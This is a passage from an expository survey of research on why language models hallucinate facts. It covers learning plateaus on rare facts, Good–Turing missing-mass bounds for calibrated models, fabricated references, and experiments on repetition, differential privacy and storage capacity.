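On this account, a small model may still be guessing about rare people from population statistics when training ends, because storing other things lowers its loss more. However, the theory assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its storage, and doesn't describe how training gets there. Forgetting could also produce a threshold, because when biographies make up a smaller share of the training data, more web text separates two appearances of the same person.

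The abrupt rise depends on all the invented people being equally common, which makes their facts cross the threshold together. In ordinary text, frequent facts cross it early and rare ones late or never, so average accuracy should rise smoothly. The paper found the same relation between model size and frequency in the public models Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, where the popularity a subject needed for reliable recall generally fell as a power of model size.

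### References that do not exist

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured such a smooth rise. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check the 8,913 references they returned. One of the authors co-founded the service, but its ratings matched the other authors' in 94 percent of cases, and it never marked an invented reference as real. Each reference got a score based on its accuracy and relevance.

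For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average score on a topic roughly followed

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. This formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation in scores. Model size alone accounts for 42 percent, and the number of works adds 18.

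By the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters scores one half on topics with about 220,000 works, and one with 405 billion does so on topics with about 800. Making a model ten times larger raises the score as much as having about 1,600 times more works on the topic. In the biography experiments, a model ten times larger could learn people who were only about 14 times rarer. The two figures measure different things. A new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts and repeats few old ones, so a topic with 1,600 times more works does not have 1,600 times more mentions of each reference.

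Even the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, had this weakness. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32. Larger models recalled less-cited papers. The median correct reference from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

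The weakest models' wrong answers are the most relevant to population guesses. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues describe these as common surnames that the model uses to fill a slot. A model that has learned what a reference looks like and which surnames are common, but not who wrote what, would produce similar references.

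Other errors fit this description less well. Of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science, eight were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The model had stored something specific and used it too often. The surnames are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Qwen3 8B always gave its most likely answer. If "Smith" is slightly more likely than any other name, it can appear repeatedly even though the model gives it a low probability. These observations also come from finished models, so they can't show whether the same models guessed more often earlier in training.

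Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) showed in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that fine-tuning can also push a model back toward such guesses. A model fine-tuned on questions about obscure subjects attended less to the subject of a question and answered 37.4 percent of new questions correctly, compared with 44.5 percent after fine-tuning on questions about well-known subjects that had the same answers.

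### The missing comparison

The most direct test would compare the distribution of a large model's wrong answers with the marginal distribution at successive checkpoints. None of these studies makes that comparison. Belrose and colleagues followed models across checkpoints but measured tokens rather than facts. Chang and colleagues followed facts but reported only the probability of the right answer. Smith and colleagues examined wrong answers, but only in finished models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper that much AI research does the same, analyzing what finished models do without asking how training produced it.

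Pythia and OLMo both have public checkpoints and training data, so such a test could be run on them. Researchers could prompt each checkpoint for the birthplaces of thousands of people, record the probability it gives each city, and count how often the training text gives each city as a birthplace. If the model is relying on population statistics, its probabilities should be nearly the same for everyone and should match those counts. As the model learns about individuals, the probabilities should begin to differ from person to person, starting with the people who appear most often in the training text.

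Real names, unlike the invented ones, give clues to where people were born. A model that has never encountered a particular Giuseppe Rossi can still infer that he was probably born in Italy. Saxe and colleagues' theory suggests that a model might first learn how common each city is as a birthplace, then which cities go with Italian names, and only then where this man was born. The test would therefore have to compare the model's answers with the birthplaces of people with similar names, as well as with those of the whole population.

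## The argument that calibrated models must err on rare facts

A person's name can give a clue to their birthplace, for example if it is Italian, but not to their birthday. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no model can learn it from that text, whatever its size or training method. A model that names a date anyway will be wrong about 364 times in 365. The statistical explanation of hallucination starts from facts like this, estimates how common they are, and identifies conditions under which a model will guess at them.

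### Estimating what the training data lack

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next fact drawn from a source is absent from the training data. Measuring it directly would require knowing the facts the data lack. Alan Turing devised an estimate that needs only the data, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. This Good–Turing estimate is the *singleton rate*, the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training examples.

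Suppose ten training examples each state a birthday. Four are about Ada, three about Ben, and one each about Cleo, Dan and Eve. Three of the ten examples are singletons, so the estimated probability that the next example is about someone new is 30 percent.

To see why this works, remove one of the ten examples at random and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They don't if the removed example was a singleton, which happens three times in ten. The removed example stands in for a new draw from the source. More exactly, a fact with probability p adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the expected singleton rate of N examples, and p(1 − p)^N to the expected missing mass. The sums of these two terms over all facts differ by at most 1/N.

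Ten examples are too few for a reliable estimate. With a million, the singleton rate is within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass at least 99 percent of the time, according to a bound that Kalai and colleagues use. The bound holds however unevenly the facts are distributed, as long as the examples are independent draws from the same source.

If all facts are equally common, the missing mass shrinks quickly as the data grow. It is about 37 percent when there are as many examples as facts, 14 percent with twice as many examples, and less than 1 percent with five times as many. It shrinks more slowly when a few facts make up most of the text and the rest are rare.

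### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model generating text without a prompt must produce false statements at a rate close to the missing mass. Their main example is posts about lunch that state who ate what, when, where and why.

The proof assumes that such facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are true. Formally, it assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in the source. This assumption excludes statements that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right without having seen them.

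False candidates must also far outnumber true ones. A person ate one lunch last Tuesday, but could have eaten thousands of other dishes in thousands of other places.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, that each document contains at most one fact, and that all the facts are true. They chose these favorable conditions to show that hallucination does not require faulty data.

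Finally, the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over the meanings of statements, not their tokens, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. They group together statements to which the model gives similar probabilities. Within each group, they replace every statement's true frequency with the group's average, then compare these averages with the model's probabilities. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the *miscalibration*. It is zero for a model that matches the true frequencies exactly, but also for one that gives every possible statement the same probability.

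Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300·|F|/|H| − 7/√N

where |F| is the number of facts, |H| the number of false statements and N the number of training documents. Suppose half of 10 million documents are singletons and there are a million false statements for every true one. The last two terms then come to only 0.25 percentage points, so at least 49.7 percent of the statements from a perfectly calibrated model are false.

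The proof starts from the Good–Turing estimate that the source gives unseen statements a total probability close to the singleton rate. A calibrated model must give them nearly the same total, because it could shift probability from unseen to seen statements only by putting both in the same group, and there are too few seen statements for this to make much difference. Nearly all of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones, because few are true and the model can't distinguish those from the rest.

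A simple example shows that the bound can't be much higher. A model could spread a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen statements, and the rest evenly over the facts in its training data. This model would be almost calibrated, and its hallucination rate would be no higher than the singleton rate. It would be a poor language model, because it would give a fact seen a thousand times the same probability as a fact seen once.

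Kalai and Vempala state that their result gives no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear more than once in its training data. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, such as catalogs, other articles and authors' web pages, so their missing mass should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these may come from limited capacity, since a model also has to store many other things.

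The bound applies separately to each type of fact, so a model may have to invent facts about people's lunches but not references. It also rests on simplifications that could make it too high or too low. Facts overlap in practice, since someone who had lunch at a restaurant last Tuesday has also eaten there at some time. Kalai and Vempala note that real documents, which contain several related facts, might lower the minimum rate of hallucination. For many models, nobody can compute calibration over meanings, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible wording of each meaning.

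### Producing answers and judging them

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that are asked questions and can reply that they don't know. They compare producing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

For each question c, let V_c be the set of valid answers and E_c the set of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday in a fixed format, E_c contains the 364 wrong dates. V_c contains the right date and, if the model may abstain, "I don't know". Answer r has probability p(r|c) under the source and p̂(r|c) under the model.

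Half of the items in the judging task are question-and-answer pairs from the source, all of them valid. The other half pair a question with a wrong answer picked at random. The language model serves as the judge, accepting an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays this threshold is 1/364. Write err_iiv for the share of items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err for the probability that an answer it produces is wrong. Theorem 1 of the paper is

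err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

where max|V_c| is the largest number of valid answers to any question. The last term measures miscalibration. If A is the set of all accepted answers, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to them.

Suppose a model knows nothing about the birthdays of a group of people, may not abstain, and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so the model rejects every date. Its only mistakes are rejecting the correct dates, which makes err_iiv one half. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

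The proof treats accepted and rejected answers separately. If the model accepts a wrong answer, it gives that answer to the question with probability greater than 1/min|E_c|. The same answer appears at most half as often in the judging task, because all the wrong answers together make up only half of the items. Accepted wrong answers therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other misjudged items are valid answers that the model rejects. If the source gives them a total probability of q, they add q/2 to err_iiv. The model's total probability for all rejected answers, valid and wrong, must be within δ of q. Very little of that probability can go to valid answers, because each question has few of them and each is below the threshold. At least q − δ − max|V_c|/min|E_c| therefore goes to wrong answers.

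A badly calibrated model can make as many errors as a calibrated one, even though the theorem doesn't require them. Suppose a model answers "3 July" with probability 1 for every unknown person. It is still wrong 364 times in 365, and err_iiv is still one half. But the model gives the accepted answers a total probability of 1, while the source gives them 1/365, so δ is 364/365. Subtracting δ reduces the theorem's lower bound on errors to zero.

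If each question has exactly one valid answer, the calibration term isn't necessary. For C possible answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that some threshold exists at which

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·err_iiv

With 365 dates and an err_iiv of one half, this gives exactly 364/365 both for guessing evenly across the dates and for always answering "3 July". Calibration therefore matters when a model has another valid reply, such as "I don't know".

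The comparison with judging also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Old *trigram* models predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot predict whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" if the pronoun appears earlier in the sentence. If both cases are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on, because it cannot represent the pattern.

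### The bound for arbitrary facts

Theorem 2 applies the comparison to facts without a pattern. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of all the others. The source answers some questions every time it mentions them and sometimes says "I don't know" to others. A model trains on N such examples. Let sr be the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N. Examples that say "I don't know" don't count as answers. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

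err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is the number of valid replies (the right answer and "I don't know"). The term with N accounts for random variation in the training sample, and δ is the same calibration term as before.

The main step in the proof is to set the answer to a question after training. This is valid when the training data never answered the question, because the trained model cannot then depend on the answer. Suppose the model accepts k of the 365 dates for an unknown person. It rejects the right date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability k/365. Right and wrong dates each make up half of the judging task, so the model is expected to misjudge half of the items whatever k is. The err_iiv from unknown people is therefore about half of the missing mass. Theorem 1 doubles it, which gives the missing mass, and the singleton rate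 estimates that mass.

Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model for which, again with a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

This model recalls every answer it has seen, even once. For a question without an answer in the training data, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its δ is zero. In the supplement to the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that δ would also be zero at any other threshold.

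The next table gives both limits for birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 percent, assuming that δ is zero.

| Training examples N | Minimum error rate for any model | Maximum for the constructed model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The lower limit is not very informative for small data sets, because the allowance for chance exceeds the singleton rate. The two limits are nearly equal for large data sets.

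The constructed model recalls all the singletons, so the theorem does not imply that models get them wrong. With the ten examples above, it would give the correct birthdays for Cleo, Dan and Eve, and its errors would be about people the examples never mention. The three singletons only indicate how often such people are likely to come up.

### Why training lowers δ and abstaining raises it

The theorem restricts a model only if δ is small. Cross-entropy training tends to make it small because, as with any miscalibrated group of answers, rescaling lowers the loss. Multiplying the probabilities of all accepted answers by s and restoring the total to 1 changes the loss to

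L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A))

and its slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A). The size of this slope is exactly δ, so the loss can't be at a minimum unless δ is zero.

For example, if the model gives the accepted answers a total probability of 0.3 and the source gives them 0.5, the slope is −0.2. Raising s lowers the loss until s reaches 2.33, where the model's total is also 0.5 and the loss has fallen by 0.087 nats.

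This argument assumes that training can make such an adjustment, which seems reasonable for a large network. As evidence, both papers cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which showed that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

A model can avoid all errors by recalling what it has seen and otherwise saying "I don't know". Its δ is then equal to the missing mass, because it abstains on every question that only the source could answer. Since the missing mass is close to sr, the lower bound falls to about zero. For large data sets and long lists of possible answers, the theorem amounts to

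err + δ ≥ sr, approximately

A model can keep its error rate, err, low only by accepting a large calibration error, δ, which cross-entropy training penalizes. Because such a model is possible, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem applies to *base models*, which have only been pretrained.

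Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that survive later training to the way benchmarks score answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the answer has a probability above t of being right. At a threshold of 90 percent, the deduction is nine points. In the version of the paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, they tested a related idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so it would lower a model's score under ordinary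 scoring. When the questions stated how much credit abstaining would earn, a version of the same method scored higher than single answers at every level of credit they tried.

### Tests with film records

The theorems set a minimum error rate, but they don't show whether real training follows it. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in training.

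Miao and Kearns's simplest models were *bigram* models, which choose each item using only the one before it. The facts were film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns repeated each record a random number of times, following a *Pareto distribution*, in which most records get few copies and some get very many. They then drew 10,000 training records from the result. By changing the shape of the distribution, they could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Each trained model generated 10,000 records, and any record not in the full list of true ones counted as a hallucination.

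As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. Under the bound, a hallucination rate of only half the singleton rate implies that the models were poorly calibrated, with miscalibration above 0.4 at a singleton rate of 100 percent. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration increased with the singleton rate.

The result does not isolate missing mass as the cause. Once a bigram model reaches a director's name, it no longer has access to the film it named, so it may continue with the genre and year of another film by the same director. More distinct records create more opportunities for such mix-ups. Some of the errors therefore come from the same weakness as those of trigram models, and a model with access to the whole record would avoid them.

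Miao and Kearns then changed the calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. They counted every pair of neighboring items in some of the training records one extra time, which made the model overconfident about those records. With 5,000 training records, doing this for 312 of them halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The reduction was largest when the singleton rate was high. It disappeared when they double-counted nearly all the records, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

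The bound also has a version for practical use. The original miscalibration term depends on the true frequencies of all statements, which nobody knows for ordinary text. The practical version replaces that term with √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training data. D is also the amount by which wrong predictions raise the cross-entropy loss above the entropy. In the film experiments, D rose and fell with the miscalibration.

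### Tests with fine-tuned models

For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four transformers on invented biographies. Two of them, T5-small and T5-large, have an encoder that reads the input in both directions and a decoder that writes the output. The other two, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, have only a decoder, like most current chatbots.

Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 different biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They used four sets of templates to vary the wording. There were 100,000 possible names but only 174 possible majors. They again used Pareto distributions to decide how often each biography appeared, which gave singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent for training sets of the same size.

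They measured two kinds of error. The *hallucination rate* was the share of false statements when the model wrote freely. *Inaccuracy* was the share of wrong answers when a prompt named a person and asked for one attribute. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because when writing freely it can write about people whose attributes it has learned.

Lower singleton rates led to faster learning, fewer hallucinations and better recall. In their main test of miscalibration, Miao and Kearns trained T5-small normally on data with a singleton rate of 27.65 percent for the first two-thirds of its training, then repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times each during the final third. The hallucination rate fell by about 40 percent. Inaccuracy dipped slightly and then returned to roughly its previous level, whereas it continued to decline in a model trained without repetition.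 The repetition therefore did not damage what the model had learned, but the model missed some of the accuracy it would have gained from further normal training.

The effect depended on the type of model and on when the repetition took place.

| Model | Repetition early | Repetition late | Repetition early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | little or no change | fewer hallucinations | little or no change |
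| GPT-2 medium and large | fewer hallucinations | more hallucinations | little or no change |

For the GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucinations by only 8 to 10 percent. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs absorb repeated examples differently because their attention mechanisms differ, but they did not test this. The bound does not explain the difference either, because it has no term for model type or the timing of repetition.

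Miao and Kearns attribute the improvement to a shift in confidence. Repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well and leaves less for uncertain statements, many of which are false. This could lower the hallucination rate in free writing simply because the model more often states facts it has seen repeatedly. They also warn that a model may become biased toward the repeated examples. When a user asks about a particular person, the question sets the subject, so the 40 percent reduction may not carry over.

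They chose the repeated examples at random. They expect repeating singletons would work better, since frequent facts gain little from a few extra exposures, but they leave this to future work.

### When miscalibration makes matters worse

Miao and Kearns made their models overconfident about true statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that another kind of miscalibration, which spreads probability more widely, increases hallucination.

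*Differentially private* training protects sensitive data by limiting how much any one example can change the model. It caps each example's contribution to the gradient and adds random noise. Smaller values of a parameter called ε mean stricter privacy and more noise.

Ramesh and colleagues first repeated the bigram experiment with invented facts about who ate what and where. Of 25,000 possible combinations, 2,000 were true, and the model trained on 200 examples. Repeating some of the examples reduced hallucination modestly and unevenly. Adding noise to the counts steadily increased hallucination, because the noise gave some probability to combinations that had never occurred.

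They then fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They had the model write an article from each title, and an automated checker compared its claims with the original article. On topics in AI, the original articles supported 37.7 percent of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent with an ε of 16 and 31.6 percent with an ε of 8. Without fine-tuning on these articles, the figure was 32.9 percent. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and an ε of 16 was statistically significant on a larger set of science articles, but not on the AI topics.

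The gap was wider for VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model that Google pretrained with differential privacy. On the science articles, 39.5 percent of its claims were supported, compared with 50.4 percent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and cannot have been trained on the articles, reached 39.1 percent.

In the fine-tuned models, private training flattened the probabilities, so that the top 90 percent of the probability was spread over more tokens. It also raised the number of times a model must see a fact to learn it. In an experiment with invented capitals, a pretrained GPT-2 model trained without noise learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 30, it needed to see a fact 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in total. With an ε of 13 or less, it did not learn even the facts that appeared that often.

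These results are compatible with the theorems. A large miscalibration term removes the guarantee of a minimum error rate, as it does for the model that always answers "3 July", but errors can still be frequent. Miscalibration reduces errors if it moves probability to known facts or to "I don't know", and increases them if it moves probability to other unsupported answers.

### Whether calibration is necessary

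One objection is that the chatbots people use are not calibrated in this sense, because later training changes their probabilities. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and write in the 2026 version that models should not hallucinate after later training and should therefore be poorly calibrated. This leaves the theorem intact, but it means the singleton rate cannot predict how often a finished chatbot will err.

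Calibration may also be a stronger assumption than the argument needs. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace it with a simpler property, the model's *innovation rate*, which is the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are few and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

If there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, any particular unseen statement is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. A model that gives some probability to an unseen statement therefore gives some to a false one with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. This adds little by itself, because a softmax gives every string at least a tiny probability. The result about rates is more informative. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

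hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 100K/|U|)

If there are a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, a model puts at least 99.99 percent of the probability it assigns outside its training data on false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. Das and Srivastava also prove a weaker limit that holds with near certainty. True statements are so rare among the unseen ones that a model that spreads its probability over many of them puts most of it on false ones, and a model that concentrates on a single statement almost certainly picks a false one.

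Calibration still matters here because it forces a model to go beyond its training data when some facts are missing. Das and Srivastava prove this without assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. When Kalai and Vempala drop that assumption, their bound gives no guarantee once the training set has more than |U|/K documents, which is a million in this example. The new bound doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but it is weaker because it divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a million facts and a missing mass of 20 percent, the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees is at most 0.00002 percent.

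Das and Srivastava trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. Each model generated the next word based on the preceding one to six words. The innovation rate was the share of generated texts that did not appear in the training data. It closely tracked the share that human labelers and four language models classified as non-reviews. This classification tests whether a text reads like a review, so a text can pass even if its claims are false. Counting every new text as innovation would also be misleading for a modern language model, which can state a fact from its training data in new wording.

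### When some unseen statements are more plausible

The assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays, but not for all facts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that it makes discovery almost impossible. If nearly all unseen statements are false and a model can't tell which are true, it has practically no chance of producing a new truth.

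They therefore divide the unseen statements into two parts. A small *frontier* contains conjectures that the training data make plausible but don't settle, and the rest are arbitrary, as in the original theory. If each statement on the frontier has between a 20 and a 50 percent chance of being true, a model that draws from it will produce, on average, one to four falsehoods for every discovery. The singleton rate now limits discoveries as well as errors, since both come from the missing mass.

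To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with different singleton rates and had them propose either changes to DNA sequences or chemical formulas with given properties. The correct answers had appeared only after the models' training data ended. In two families of models, training sets with higher singleton rates consistently led to more correct proposals. The relation weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

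Kalai and Vempala limited their theorem to arbitrary facts, and they also give a version that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, by up to a fixed factor. The objection is therefore more about how widely the theorem applies than whether it is correct. Birthplaces are an intermediate case, since a model that uses the clues in names will guess them right more often than the theorem for arbitrary facts implies.

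## How the two explanations fit together and where they part

The order in which models learn explains errors about facts that are in the training text but that the model has not yet stored, while the missing-mass argument explains errors about facts that are absent from the text. Both kinds of error can occur in the same model, and we can count them using a small invented corpus.

### Counting the errors in one corpus

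Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 mentions of birthdays. It names 8,000 people ten times each and another 20,000 people once, so its singleton rate is 20 percent. By the Good–Turing estimate, about one in five further mentions from the same source would name someone new. The estimate for a corpus of this size is within 1.9 percentage points of the missing mass at least 99 percent of the time, according to the bound that Kalai and colleagues use.

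Suppose also that the 20,000 people named once belong to a pool of a million equally rare people, who together account for a fifth of all mentions. Then 80 percent of new questions from this source are about one of the 8,000 frequently named people, 19.6 percent are about someone the corpus never names, and only 0.4 percent are about one of the 20,000.

The next table gives the error rates of a model that must always name a date. When it has not stored a birthday, it picks one of 365 equally likely dates at random.

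| Birthdays the model has stored | Errors on questions taken from the corpus | Errors on new questions from the source |
|---|---|---|
| None (the plateau) | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| The 8,000 people named ten times | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Everyone in the corpus | 0% | 19.5% |

On the plateau, about four in five errors on new questions concern people whose birthdays are in the corpus, and more training can remove these errors. The rest concern people who never appear in the corpus. A model can reliably avoid those errors only by declining to answer.

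Storing the people named once hardly changes the error rate on new questions, because each is so unlikely to come up again. But for a user who asks about one of those 20,000 people, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 99.7 percent to zero. A test made up only of new questions would not show this difference.

Ten mentions may also be too few for a model to store a fact. When Lu and Zhang mixed biographies into web text, recall was about 20 percent after roughly ten exposures. At that rate, a model that read this corpus once would get about 84 percent of new questions wrong, more than four times the singleton rate.

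### The plateau model and the theorems

On the plateau, the model is like the earlier birthday guesser, which gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold for accepting an answer. It counts as calibrated, with a δ of zero, but misjudges half of the items in the judging task.

The bound from Kalai and colleagues' general theorem then depends on how many replies count as valid, because the theorem subtracts up to 1/364 for each valid reply that a model might give despite rejecting it. If only the right date is valid, the bound almost equals the true error rate of 99.73 percent. If "I don't know" is also valid, the bound drops to 1 − 2/364, or 99.45 percent. The plateau model never says "I don't know", so the second subtraction is unnecessary for it.

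This hardly matters with 365 dates, but it does with a short list of answers. In the eight-city population, the bound is 85.7 percent if only the right city is valid and 71.4 percent if "I don't know" is also valid. The true error rate is 87.5 percent in both cases.

The calculation changes slightly if a random tenth of the source's replies are "I don't know." The plateau model then gives that reply a probability of 0.1 for everyone. This is above the threshold, so the model accepts the reply, and δ is still zero because the source gives it the same probability. The bound is 89.5 percent and the true error rate is 89.8 percent.

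A real network would not give all the dates exactly equal probabilities, and a deviation of 0.3 percent is enough to lift a date above the threshold. Suppose the model gives half the dates 1 percent too much probability and the other half 1 percent too little. It accepts about half of the right dates and half of the wrong ones, so it still misclassifies half of the items. Since δ rises to only 0.005, the bound is still about 99 percent.

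The singleton theorem tells us much less about this model. With 100,000 mentions, its allowance for chance is 33 percentage points, which is more than the singleton rate, so it guarantees nothing. With ten million mentions in the same proportions, it guarantees an error rate of at least 15.3 percent, and this guarantee approaches 19.5 percent as the text grows. The guarantee can't go higher because the theorem has to hold for every learning method, including one that stores the whole corpus.

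The general theorem's bound depends on the model's misjudgments, so it falls as the model learns. If "I don't know" counts as valid, the bound is 99.5 percent on the plateau, 19.5 percent once the model has stored the 8,000 frequently named people, and 19.1 percent once it has stored everyone.

Kalai and colleagues treat "poor models" as a separate cause of error from arbitrary facts. This category includes models that could represent the right answers but fit the data badly. A network on the plateau matches this description. Their theorem gives the number of errors that must follow from a bad fit. The learning-order explanation adds the reason a network capable of storing the facts fits them badly for part of its training.

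### Limited storage

A model may also lack room for a fact. Nichani and colleagues prove a limit for this case in their Theorem 7. They rank the possible questions by frequency, so that p(1) ≥ p(2) ≥ …, and choose the answer to each one at random from M possibilities. A learner sees all the answers but can keep only B bits of information about them. Its expected loss is then at least

log M × Σ p(x), summed over all x from B/log M (rounded up)

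One answer takes log₂ M bits to store, so the learner has room for about B/log₂ M answers. It does best by storing the answers to the most frequent questions. It can only guess on the rest, so its loss on them equals the no-knowledge baseline.

Storing one birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits, so storing the birthdays of the 8,000 frequently named people takes about 68,000 bits. A model with exactly that capacity has no information about the remaining fifth of the questions, so its average loss is at least a fifth of ln 365, or 1.18 nats. With half the capacity, it can store only 4,000 birthdays and has to guess on 60 percent of the questions, which raises the minimum loss to 3.54 nats. The learner in the theorem has seen every answer, including those for the million rare people, so none of this loss comes from missing data.

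If frequencies follow a power law, with p(x) proportional to x^(−α) and α above 1, the loss can fall no faster than B^(1−α) as the storage B grows. If α is 1.5, for example, quadrupling the storage at best halves the loss.

The same power law determines how much a text leaves out. A text of N draws omits most of the facts that its source would mention less than once in N draws on average, and the total probability of these facts falls as N^(−(α−1)/α). When α is 1.5, halving that probability takes eight times as much text. A model that needs about 100 exposures to store a fact also fails on facts that appear in the text fewer times than that. Together, these facts and the missing ones have about five times the total probability of the missing facts alone.

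In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information language models store by training models similar to GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million invented people. From the loss on names and attributes, they calculated the least information each model must have stored. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with a later estimate of 3.6 bits into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

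By these figures, lack of room is an unlikely explanation for the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' biography model. Each person's six attributes contain about 59 bits, so 64,000 people require 3.8 million bits. The model had 44 million parameters, so even at 1 bit per parameter, the attributes would fill less than a tenth of its capacity. The model was trained on each person only about 32 times, which probably reduced what it could store, but it's unlikely that this reduced it enough to cause the plateau.

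Training on rare facts can also reduce how many frequent facts a model stores. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took one-eighth of the training text from biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest described people from a population of 100 million, so large that most of them appeared no more than twice. With 100 exposures to each fact they wanted it to learn, the model stored about 20 times less of that information than it did without the other biographies. The factor fell to 3 with 300 exposures and to 1.3 with 1,000.

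When the other seven-eighths of the training text repeatedly described only 1,000 people, the model stored as much useful information as before. The damage therefore came from the variety of rarely repeated facts, not from the amount of extra text. Adding a special token before each useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

A high singleton rate can accompany many errors for two reasons. It indicates that the text leaves out many of the source's facts, and the singletons themselves can slow the model in storing facts that the text repeats. The missing-mass argument covers only the first reason.

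### Why a calibrated model can be overconfident about unseen people

A calibrated model in the birthday example would give each date a probability of 1/365 for anyone whose birthday it had not stored. Zucchet and colleagues' model, by contrast, gave some answers about unseen people too much probability once it began to recall the people in its training data.

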